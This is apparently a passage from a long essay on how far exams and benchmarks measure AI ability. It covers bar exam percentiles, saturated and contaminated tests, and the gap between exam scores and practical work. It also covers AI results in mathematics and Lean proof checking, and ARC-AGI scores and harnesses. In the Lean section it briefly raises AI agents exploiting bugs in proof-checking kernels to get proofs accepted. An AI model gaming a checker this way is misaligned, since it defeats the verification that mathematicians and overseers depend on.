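|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez told a legal education course that the right comparison group for GPT-4's bar exam score depends on the claim being made, according to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. First-time candidates are the fairest group for judging how well GPT-4 does on the exam, and people who passed are the fairest for comparing it with lawyers. GPT-4 scored around the middle of both groups, and its writing was weaker than its multiple-choice answers.

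GPT-4's score on the written part of the bar exam is itself uncertain. Before marking, official markers train on a detailed guide for each question and practise on 30 sample essays until they agree with one another. GPT-4's markers were lawyers who reported no training in marking bar exams. They compared its essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose scores were unpublished, and at first they knew which essays GPT-4 had written.

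Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result, getting 75.6% correct against the original 75.7%, but the score depended on how he put the questions. With only "Please answer the following question" as an instruction, GPT-4 got 70.9%, which is at the 64th percentile of first-time candidates. With worked examples and a carefully written prompt, it got 79.5%, which is at the 87th. A human candidate's result does not usually depend so heavily on the wording of the instructions, and a single percentile for GPT-4 doesn't show how much its score varies with the prompt.

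His own percentiles are also estimates and could be off by several points if the bell curve is a poor fit, but no plausible correction would put GPT-4 in the top 10% of first-time candidates. The improvement over GPT-3.5 is much better supported. In three and a half months, OpenAI's best public model rose from the 2nd to the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates.

### What a top mark hides

GPT-4 got the highest possible grade in AP Biology, an exam for American high school students. Because 15% of candidates get that grade, OpenAI could only place GPT-4 at the 85th percentile. Nobody can tell from the exam whether it knew slightly more biology than a good student or much more.

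Any test with a maximum score can hide large differences between strong systems. Suppose one system gets 1 question in 100 wrong on average, and another gets 1 in 10,000 wrong. On a test of 100 questions, the second will almost always score 100%, but the first will also do so about 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Chess ratings have no such limit, because a stronger program can keep beating the previous best.

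Chance also blurs the differences lower down. If a system scores a fraction p on n questions, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the examiner drew a different set of equally difficult questions. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The system's true level could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%, so a rival's score of 92% on another such test is little evidence that the rival is better. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, a score of 93% has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

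A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. MMLU took more than three years to saturate. OpenAI's o3 beat the specialists' baseline on GPQA Diamond with 87.7% in late 2024, barely a year after the benchmark's release. Even the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is now saturated, with a score of 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

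Adding wrong options can keep a multiple-choice exam useful for a while longer. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, which cuts the expected score from guessing from 25% to 10%, and its questions require more reasoning. Stanford HAI notes that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. By early 2026, though, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro all scored between 87% and 91.2%. The test has over 12,000 questions, so the standard error of each score is only about 0.3 points. That is small enough to distinguish the first model from the fifteenth, but not most models ranked next to each other.

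### Leaked questions and wrong answers

A high score means less if the model saw the questions in training. Before reporting GPT-4's results, OpenAI took short strings of characters from the exam questions and searched the training data for them. This finds exact copies but can miss reworded or translated questions. Outsiders can't run a better check, because OpenAI has not released the data. *Caveat Lector* (2024) and *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) both make this criticism of the bar exam result.

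Soon after GPT-4's release, the programmer Horace He gave it 20 easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. It solved all ten that were old enough to be in its training data and none of the ten newer ones. The sample is tiny and covers only programming, but contamination would produce this pattern.

The best protection against a model having seen the exam in training is to use a new paper. In 2025 the Japanese company LifePrompt gave OpenAI's o1 that year's University of Tokyo entrance exam, which the university had written after the model's training data ended. Teachers from a chain of cram schools marked the answers, and o1 scored high enough to enter the university's most competitive course, which leads to medicine. A general language model had therefore met the Todai Robot project's goal, four years after the original deadline.

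Exams that researchers assemble for machines also tend to contain more mistakes than official exams. A team at the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere rechecked thousands of MMLU questions in 2024 and estimated that 6.5% had errors, such as a wrong answer in the key or two correct options. In virology the figure was 57%. A system that knew every subject perfectly might therefore score only about 94%, close to the best models' 92%.

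Humanity's Last Exam has the same problem, but worse. In 2025 the research group FutureHouse found that published evidence conflicted with the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. The organisers reviewed similar questions and estimated a figure closer to 18%. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting about a millisecond, and many chemists would doubt that it is a gas.

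The way the organisers chose questions probably made this worse. They kept questions that leading models got wrong according to the answer key. A question with a mistake in its key passes that filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

Some estimates of how many test questions are faulty are misleading. Stanford HAI gives rates of up to 42% for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. But the axis of the chart behind this claim is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If so, the rate for the whole test is much lower.

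### Passing an exam and doing the job

An exam may not predict what a machine can do outside the exam, because a machine can pass without abilities that examiners take for granted in people. This is true even if the exam is new, contains no mistakes and is hard enough to separate the best systems.

The bar exam may be a poor test of legal ability because it covers general principles, not the detailed law of any one state, and because practising lawyers don't spend their days on multiple-choice questions. These weaknesses apply to human candidates too, but Martínez adds that people sit the exam from memory, while a model that has absorbed an enormous amount of legal text is in effect taking it with the books open. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) repeats the point. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since lawyers also learn by reading and GPT-4 could not look anything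 up during the test, but the exam does reward the kind of recall that language models are best at.

GPT-4's performance on legal research questions is evidence that the bar exam was a poor guide to its ability. In a study published in 2025, a Stanford team gave it about 200 of these questions, and 43% of its answers stated something false or cited a source that did not support what they said. Someone who had passed the bar exam might not know all the answers, but would be very unlikely to make them up nearly half the time.

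In a medical study, language models identified conditions well on their own but did not help people identify them. Researchers at Oxford, led by Andrew Bean, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some people could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than the control group.

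Participants often left out important symptoms and didn't always pick up on the model's correct suggestions. An exam question lists the relevant facts in a clear order, which a worried patient typically can't do. Doctors learn to draw those facts out during years of supervised practice, so a medical licensing exam doesn't need to test that skill in writing.

A model with good exam results can still be useful in a clinic. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool based on GPT-4o that warned clinicians when they might be making a mistake. Over nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI had an interest in a good result. But the contrast with the Oxford study makes sense, because a clinician knows which facts to record and can judge the advice. GPT-4o had the same medical knowledge in both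 studies, and nobody could have predicted from its exam scores that it would help one group and not the other.

Newer models are much better than those in the studies above, but they still sometimes fail where a person with the same exam results would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a group.

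Part of this drop is simple arithmetic. A system with a 97% chance of getting each of four unrelated questions right will get all four right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). This matters in practice because a doctor or lawyer has to get many easy things right in a row. Passing an exam with a pass mark of 60% or 70% is very weak evidence of that kind of reliability.

Defenders of exams can reply that exams are still useful for ranking models. Ranking only requires that models with higher scores tend to be more capable in general, even if a score doesn't mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. The bar exam did well by this standard, since GPT-4 scored far higher than GPT-3.5 and lawyers who tried both would have agreed that it was much better.

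Combining many tests makes the ranking more reliable and lets researchers replace a saturated test with a harder one. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. As the title indicates, the order changes with the subject. Exams are therefore reasonable evidence that one model is generally better than another, particularly when the gap is large, but poor evidence that either can do a lawyer's or a doctor's work. Researchers have to test models on real jobs to find out whether they can do them.

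### Are machines superhuman at exams?

The best models clearly outscore most people on ordinary multiple-choice exams, including most people who have studied for them. Whether the models are superhuman depends on whether they are being judged on one exam or on many subjects at once.

A single exam with a maximum score can't show that a machine is better than the best humans. Hundreds of students get a perfect score on the SAT each year, and a machine can at most tie with them. It might finish in seconds, but the exam gives no marks for speed.

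The claim is well supported for breadth. The human baseline for GPQA Diamond comes from biologists, physicists and chemists who each answered questions in their own field, so a model that scores 93% has beaten a panel of specialists. No individual has sat the whole test under the same conditions, but people answering questions outside their field scored only about 22%, even with web access. The claim very likely holds for Humanity's Last Exam too. A score of 38% is far from full marks, but it's hard to imagine one person getting close to it on an exam that covers ancient languages, anatomy and advanced mathematics.

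AI performance on essay exams is harder to judge because there are few results from blind marking. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* recounts that when law professors at the University of Minnesota marked ChatGPT's exams blind, it averaged a C+, below most of their students, and often missed the main issues. In 2025, professors at the University of Maryland gave o3 grades from B to A+ on eight law finals. Those grades put o3 among the good students. A newer model would probably do better, although it couldn't score above an A+.

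## How far has AI come in mathematics, from contests to open problems?

Mathematics has no upper limit on difficulty, so it can still test AI systems that get full marks on exams. Its problems range from school arithmetic to conjectures that have remained unsolved for more than a century. Checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it, and software can now check many proofs completely. Unsolved problems also avoid the worst kind of contamination, because training data can't contain a solution that nobody has found.

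Mathematics is also unusually easy to train on because a developer can reward a model for each correct answer without paying anyone to mark it. Similarly, AlphaZero could learn from millions of games because the rules determined who won.

### Olympiads and programming contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants get six problems over two days, each worth up to seven points. They must write full proofs, so a lucky guess earns very little.

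| Contest | AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | 28 of 42 points (Google DeepMind) | Gold medals started at 29 |
| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points (DeepSeek) | Best entrant scored 90 |
| IMO 2025 | 35 of 42 points (OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | Gold medals started at 35 |
| ICPC final 2025 | 12 of 12 problems (OpenAI) | Best team solved 11 |
| IMO 2026 | 42 of 42 points (Huawei and Xiaohongshu) | 7 of 666 contestants got full marks |

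In 2024, people had to translate the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems into a formal language for DeepMind's programs, which spent up to three days on some of them. A year later, language models read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the students' time limit. IMO markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to grade its own. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reported perfect scores by two Chinese companies, and NDTV reported how many students matched them.

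The Putnam score is less reliable than it looks because DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published it almost a year after the contest, when solutions were already online. The start-up Axiom provided better evidence in December 2025, when its program attempted a new Putnam paper on the day of the contest. It solved eight of the 12 problems within the students' time limit and the other four over the following days. The Putnam was one of the two milestones that Steve Newman thought met all his conditions in 2023, and machines reached it about two years later.

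The ICPC is the top programming contest for universities. Teams of three have five hours to solve problems that are largely mathematical puzzles, and a computer tests each program they submit. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems and an unreleased model solved the last (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025).

These contests show that AI systems can match or beat the best students. They are weaker evidence of the ability to do research, because every contest problem has a solution that a student could find in a few hours. The mathematician Daniel Litt says in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that contest problems, unlike research problems, use a finite set of known techniques.

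### FrontierMath

Epoch AI designed its benchmark FrontierMath to be closer to research. According to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), experts wrote 350 original problems, many of which could take a specialist hours or days. Three tiers contain 300 of them, and Tier 4 contains the 50 hardest. For each problem, a model submits its final answer as computer code and gets one point or none. Nobody reads its reasoning, so it can score by guessing a pattern it could not prove.

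When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, every model solved less than 2% of the problems. The next year, Epoch invited about 40 people, mostly mathematicians, to try 23 of the easier ones in teams, with four and a half hours and internet access. The average team solved 19%, and 35% were solved by at least one of the eight teams. OpenAI's o4-mini, a fairly small model, solved about 22%. Specialists with several days would surely have done better, so the human scores reflect the benchmark's breadth more than mathematicians' ability.

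An audit later found serious errors in 42% of the original problems, according to Digital Applied (2026). Epoch AI released a corrected set of 338 problems in June 2026. Scores rose for all models, but the rankings changed little. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Tier 4, the hardest tier, with about 88%. By late September, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol ranked first in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* with 100%, saturating a tier that had been a research-level challenge little more than a year earlier.

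Epoch AI's next benchmark consists of unsolved problems. Its *FrontierMath* "Open Problems" page lists 50, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one is extremely hard, but a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments. In August 2026, three people and Claude found one.

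The mathematicians who contribute problems estimate how many others have seriously tried each one, with estimates ranging from 2–4 people to 50–100. They also rate how much a solution would matter. In March 2026, Epoch AI removed a problem for which an AI had produced a solution, having decided that no solution would be worth publishing. That could be an honest correction or a small case of the AI effect. Rating problems before anyone solves them guards well against the AI effect, but only if the ratings then stay fixed.

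### How software checks a proof

Mathematicians use proof assistants to check general theorems, which a program for checking one matrix can't do. The most popular proof assistant is Lean, a programming language for writing exact definitions, theorems and proofs.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, you define an even number as twice a whole number, state the theorem for any two such numbers, 2m and 2n, and supply the step 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean breaks this into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. Basic facts of arithmetic are already proved in Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics. Writing proofs this way used to be so laborious that few people did it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that AI has now made it practical for mathematicians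 to check their own papers.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sets out four questions to ask about an AI-generated proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the intended theorem? Fermat's Last Theorem rules out aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so an author who forgets to exclude it has written something false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.
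2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean accepts all of it without an error? Anthropic's formal version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not some other one?
4. Could the proof depend on a bug in the kernel?

The last question became more urgent in 2026, because AI agents proved very good at finding such bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent exploit one unless someone asked it to. The safest precaution is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Lean now comes with four extra checkers, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One of them, con-leche,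 has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory is consistent and the software running it works properly.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and said the model had solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or roughly 6% of the problems the model tried. Each result took about three hours of the computing behind OpenAI's most expensive chatbot subscription, at a cost the paper very roughly estimates at between $100 and $1,000.

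OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics. None of the three had come with Lean code. But Lean code doesn't guarantee that a computer has checked a paper's main result. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and Buzzard expects most of the results to pass the remaining checks.

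Among the most important results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about the limits of approximation. Suppose you want to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Nobody knows a fast way to find the best division for every network, but a method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It has similar consequences for many other problems. OpenAI also released a formal version of the proof in Lean. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, says the proof introduces a completely new construction.

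### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers for which this sum has no finite value. Apart from some well-understood zeros at negative even numbers, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that the real part is always exactly 1/2.

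These zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a standard estimate. If none has a real part above θ, the error is at most roughly x^θ. Before October 2026, nobody had proved such a limit on the zeros for any θ below 1. One of OpenAI's papers proved it for θ = 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is the case θ = 1/2, the smallest possible value.

There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. If we ignore smaller factors, OpenAI's result limits the error in the estimate of this count to about 10²¹, or 5% of the total. The Riemann hypothesis, if true, would limit it to about 10¹², or one part in 18 billion.

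Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who was surprised that anyone could prove such a strong partial result without proving the full hypothesis. The full proof came six weeks later. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he had found it with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks 17 million lines is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

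The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and answered all four of Buzzard's questions:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code.
- Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

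Claude had written con-leche, one of these checkers, under Breitner's supervision, so it matters that checkers from other people agreed.

On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand in traditional prose. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems with it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Experts would normally take months or years to check a prose proof of that length, whereas Alpöge's far longer proof took a day to check.

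### Counting the solved problems

Because a few famous proofs could reflect luck or unusual effort, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) examined the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four.

A ranking by mentions favours problems with well-known names in busy fields, and it gives a problem that took a century to solve the same weight as one that was much discussed but hardly attempted. Neither bias could plausibly explain so large a jump. Leech and colleagues report a similar result using a different list: OpenAI's release included apparent proofs of 90 of its top 500 problems. AI models drew up that list, so it is a less independent guide to what mathematicians care about.

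Only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, which also counts against the common explanation that AI succeeds mainly by finding them. Someone can find a counterexample to a general claim by searching through huge numbers of cases, much as Deep Blue searched through chess positions. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The two AI figures are not independent, because many of the same results probably appear in both.

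### How much of the work was the machine's?

The amount of human help varied widely. OpenAI's model produced most of the October results from a single prompt each, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them. A prompt can state only the problem or also include a promising method, so outsiders can't tell how much help the unpublished prompts contained. OpenAI also says that the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from its standard procedure.

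Alpöge spent months working with Claude on the full Riemann hypothesis. He says he started with an easier version and later moved the search to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A specialist's choice of direction may have saved the model from thousands of dead ends, so the proof is better evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together than of what the AI could have done alone. But number theorists had been choosing directions for 167 years without finding a proof, so Claude's contribution can't have been small.

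Epoch AI at first credited AI only with solutions a model found entirely by itself, and credited people with the rest. Under that rule, in August 2026 it credited people with solving a problem about the mathematical object M₂₃, although one of the solvers said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. The following month it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. It suggests that anyone who must label each solution as either human or AI should count these as AI.

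That suggestion makes sense for measuring what AI has changed, but it would be a misleading measure of what AI can do unaided, because a result that depended on human guidance doesn't show that AI could have reached it alone. OpenAI's October results are better evidence of independent ability than the Riemann proof, although the proof is more famous.

### Posing questions and building theories

djbinder calls AI superhuman at solving open problems. The description is fair if the comparison is with any one person, since no mathematician has solved hundreds of open problems in so many fields, let alone at a few hours of work for each. The model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems that OpenAI gave it, but most mathematicians would be delighted to solve one in ten.

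Besides solving problems, mathematicians decide which questions are worth asking and invent definitions that make hard questions manageable. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis writes that the real innovation in his best paper was a pair of definitions, not the theorem they helped to prove. He never published the paper in a journal, but other people used its language in a 700-page book.

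Whether AI can invent ideas of this kind is still in dispute. Before the autumn of 2026, Litt said that models had not really succeeded on problems that required creativity. Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof suggests that this is no longer true. Other results are closer to clever recombination. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that he recognised one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He nevertheless called the solutions "deeply creative" and pointed out that human mathematicians are also said to rely on a few favourite tricks. A definition of creativity that excludes recombining known methods would also exclude a great deal of good human research.

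The claim that people choose questions better than AI is largely untested. People picked the 4,000 problems that OpenAI used, and Riemann posed his hypothesis long before there were computers. A model that is only given questions can't show whether it can ask good ones. A benchmark for this would also be hard to build, because no software can check whether a question is interesting. Even experts disagree about which ones are. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Thomas Bloom, one of the editors of the Open Problems list, says he expects every mathematician to wonder why some of the problems are on it.

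Mathematicians have reacted to the results with both excitement and distress. Tim Santens, who had thought of OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction", expects the discipline to change massively. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, complaining that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, rejects that complaint but wants human understanding to remain central. He thinks people who understood the ideas in all 372 sets of results could do many new things with them, some practical.

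A proof normally shows mathematicians why a theorem is true and gives them methods to use elsewhere. The Riemann proof has so far done little of either, because nobody can learn much by reading 17 million lines of code. Aaronson expects extracting its ideas to take years. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry, that the rush to convert all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage if people do it badly. AI may well help explain its own proofs, but mathematicians will have to judge those explanations themselves, because a proof-checking kernel can't certify them.

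## Does skill at one task predict skill at others?

By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been an open problem about networks since the 1970s, but had scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ordinary people can finish. The low score puzzled OpenAI, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A person who can settle a famous conjecture could almost certainly finish a puzzle game, so it was natural to expect the same of the model.

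Every milestone invites an inference of this kind:

1. People who do this task well have high general ability.
2. This machine does the task well.
3. So this machine has high general ability.

The opening statement is only about people, so the conclusion doesn't follow unless whatever connects the task to general ability in people also connects them in machines.

Even in people, the connection can be weaker than it looks. In 2016, Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined earlier studies of chess players and found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. That correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in skill (0.24² ≈ 0.06), although it might be higher in a sample with more people who had never taken up chess.

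François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) why skill at one task predicts skill at others in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability they could have used to learn something else. A machine's designers can instead build in what they know, as IBM did with Deep Blue's evaluation function, or give the machine far more practice than any person could have, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero's 44 million games. Chollet calls this "buying" skill. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a developer can reach almost any level of performance at a task without making the system better at learning anything else.

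On this view, people who complain about the AI effect are wrong to look for intelligence in the finished program. The programmers of a champion chess program needed a great deal of intelligence to write it, but the program itself has only skill at chess.

Language models are a harder case than chess programs. OpenAI didn't build GPT-4 to pass the bar exam, so its passing score was better evidence of broad ability than Deep Blue's victory was. But the score doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have done in a subject that was rare in its training data.

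### Chollet's alternative

Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In outline, his definition of intelligence is the average, over a range of tasks, of

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system's practice covered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. If two systems reach the same skill at a task, but one needed a hundred times as much prior knowledge and experience, that system's score on the task is a hundred times lower. The full formula also weights some tasks more than others and averages over different courses of training.

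Chollet defines these quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that does a given job, and no general method can calculate that length. So he also published a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), designed to hold priors and experience roughly constant. Its puzzles require only "core knowledge" that people acquire very early, such as what an object is, how to count small numbers and what "inside" means. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver sees only a few examples of it.

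A puzzle consists of pairs of grids, with up to 30 squares on a side and ten possible colours. The solver works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then applies the same change to a test grid. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has several coloured shapes, and the second leaves out the top and bottom ones, whatever their size or colour. A simpler rule, deleting the smallest shapes, doesn't fit all the examples. The correct answer is the test grid without its top and bottom shapes. A single wrong square makes the whole answer wrong.

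### From 0% to saturation, three times

Language models' scores on these puzzles rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a post by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when given 172 times as much computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has since released two harder versions.

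| Version | Human baseline | Earlier AI score | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% average for crowd workers; 97% and 98% for two testers | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (ten releases) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | About 60% for the average tester; at least two people solved every puzzle | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 100% by definition | 0.5% (best model at launch) | 100% (GPT-6.2, with its developer's software); 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, standard software) |

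Most of the best scores come from ARC Prize's leaderboard, but those for ARC-AGI-3 under the standard software come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The human baselines for ARC-AGI-1 differ so much because they come from different people and different puzzles. The two testers in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) tried the private set, and nobody has published how they were chosen. The 64% comes from a study of 1,729 crowd workers, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives their results on the public evaluation set. Nearly every puzzle in that set was solved by at least one of the ten workers who tried it, so "easy for humans" describes a small group working separately better than one person picked at random.

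ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still grids with games. The player receives a 64-by-64 grid and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number a typical successful newcomer needed, which makes ARC-AGI-3 the most direct measure of learning efficiency in the series. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human as the baseline, but dropped it after finding that one unlucky early choice could ruin a good player's score, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

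Measured by the number of actions it needed, GPT-6 Astra learned faster than people do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

GPT-6 Astra's best run, however, cost far more per game than human testers did. The run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games that ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* counts in the main test set. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it. But the cost of reaching a given score on these tests has tended to fall very quickly. Reaching 75% on ARC-AGI-1 cost about $200 a puzzle with the early o3, and 49 cents with Gemini 3 Pro less than a year later,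 according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The winner of the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition spent about 20 cents a puzzle. In December 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported 87% on that test's public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for 12 hours.

### The software around the model

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 partly resulted from how ARC Prize ran the test. A language model plays through a harness, the software that passes it each new screen and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness kept only the notes a model wrote and discarded the rest of its reasoning after each move. When OpenAI turned on two ordinary settings, one that kept the reasoning and one that condensed long histories, the model's score on the public games rose from 13% to 38%.

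Chollet accepted the change. He told The Decoder that a harness is unfair if it was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of it, but that general settings available to every customer are fine if the tester reports them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results both ways. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it tests them all under the same conditions. OpenAI's settings seem fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players don't forget their reasoning after every move.

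A harness can also contribute some of the intelligence. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (July 2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues made existing models write down each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They got about 99% on the public games without changing the models. The researchers deserve some of the credit for the learning, because they told the models how to investigate a game. Six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra was inventing its own compact notation for objects, rules and plans without instructions from a harness.

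### Can a developer buy skill at ARC?

Chollet's objection to chess also applies to his own test, ARC, if developers can train for it. OpenAI trained an early version of o3 on ARC's public practice puzzles. The private puzzles have different rules but share a format and style with the public ones, and a system can get better at both. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

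The 2026 competition supports that objection. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score on the private leaderboard. A model that small presumably can't do much else, so a respectable ARC score doesn't require general ability. General-purpose models still get the best scores, but the same would be true of many tests that nobody considers a measure of intelligence.

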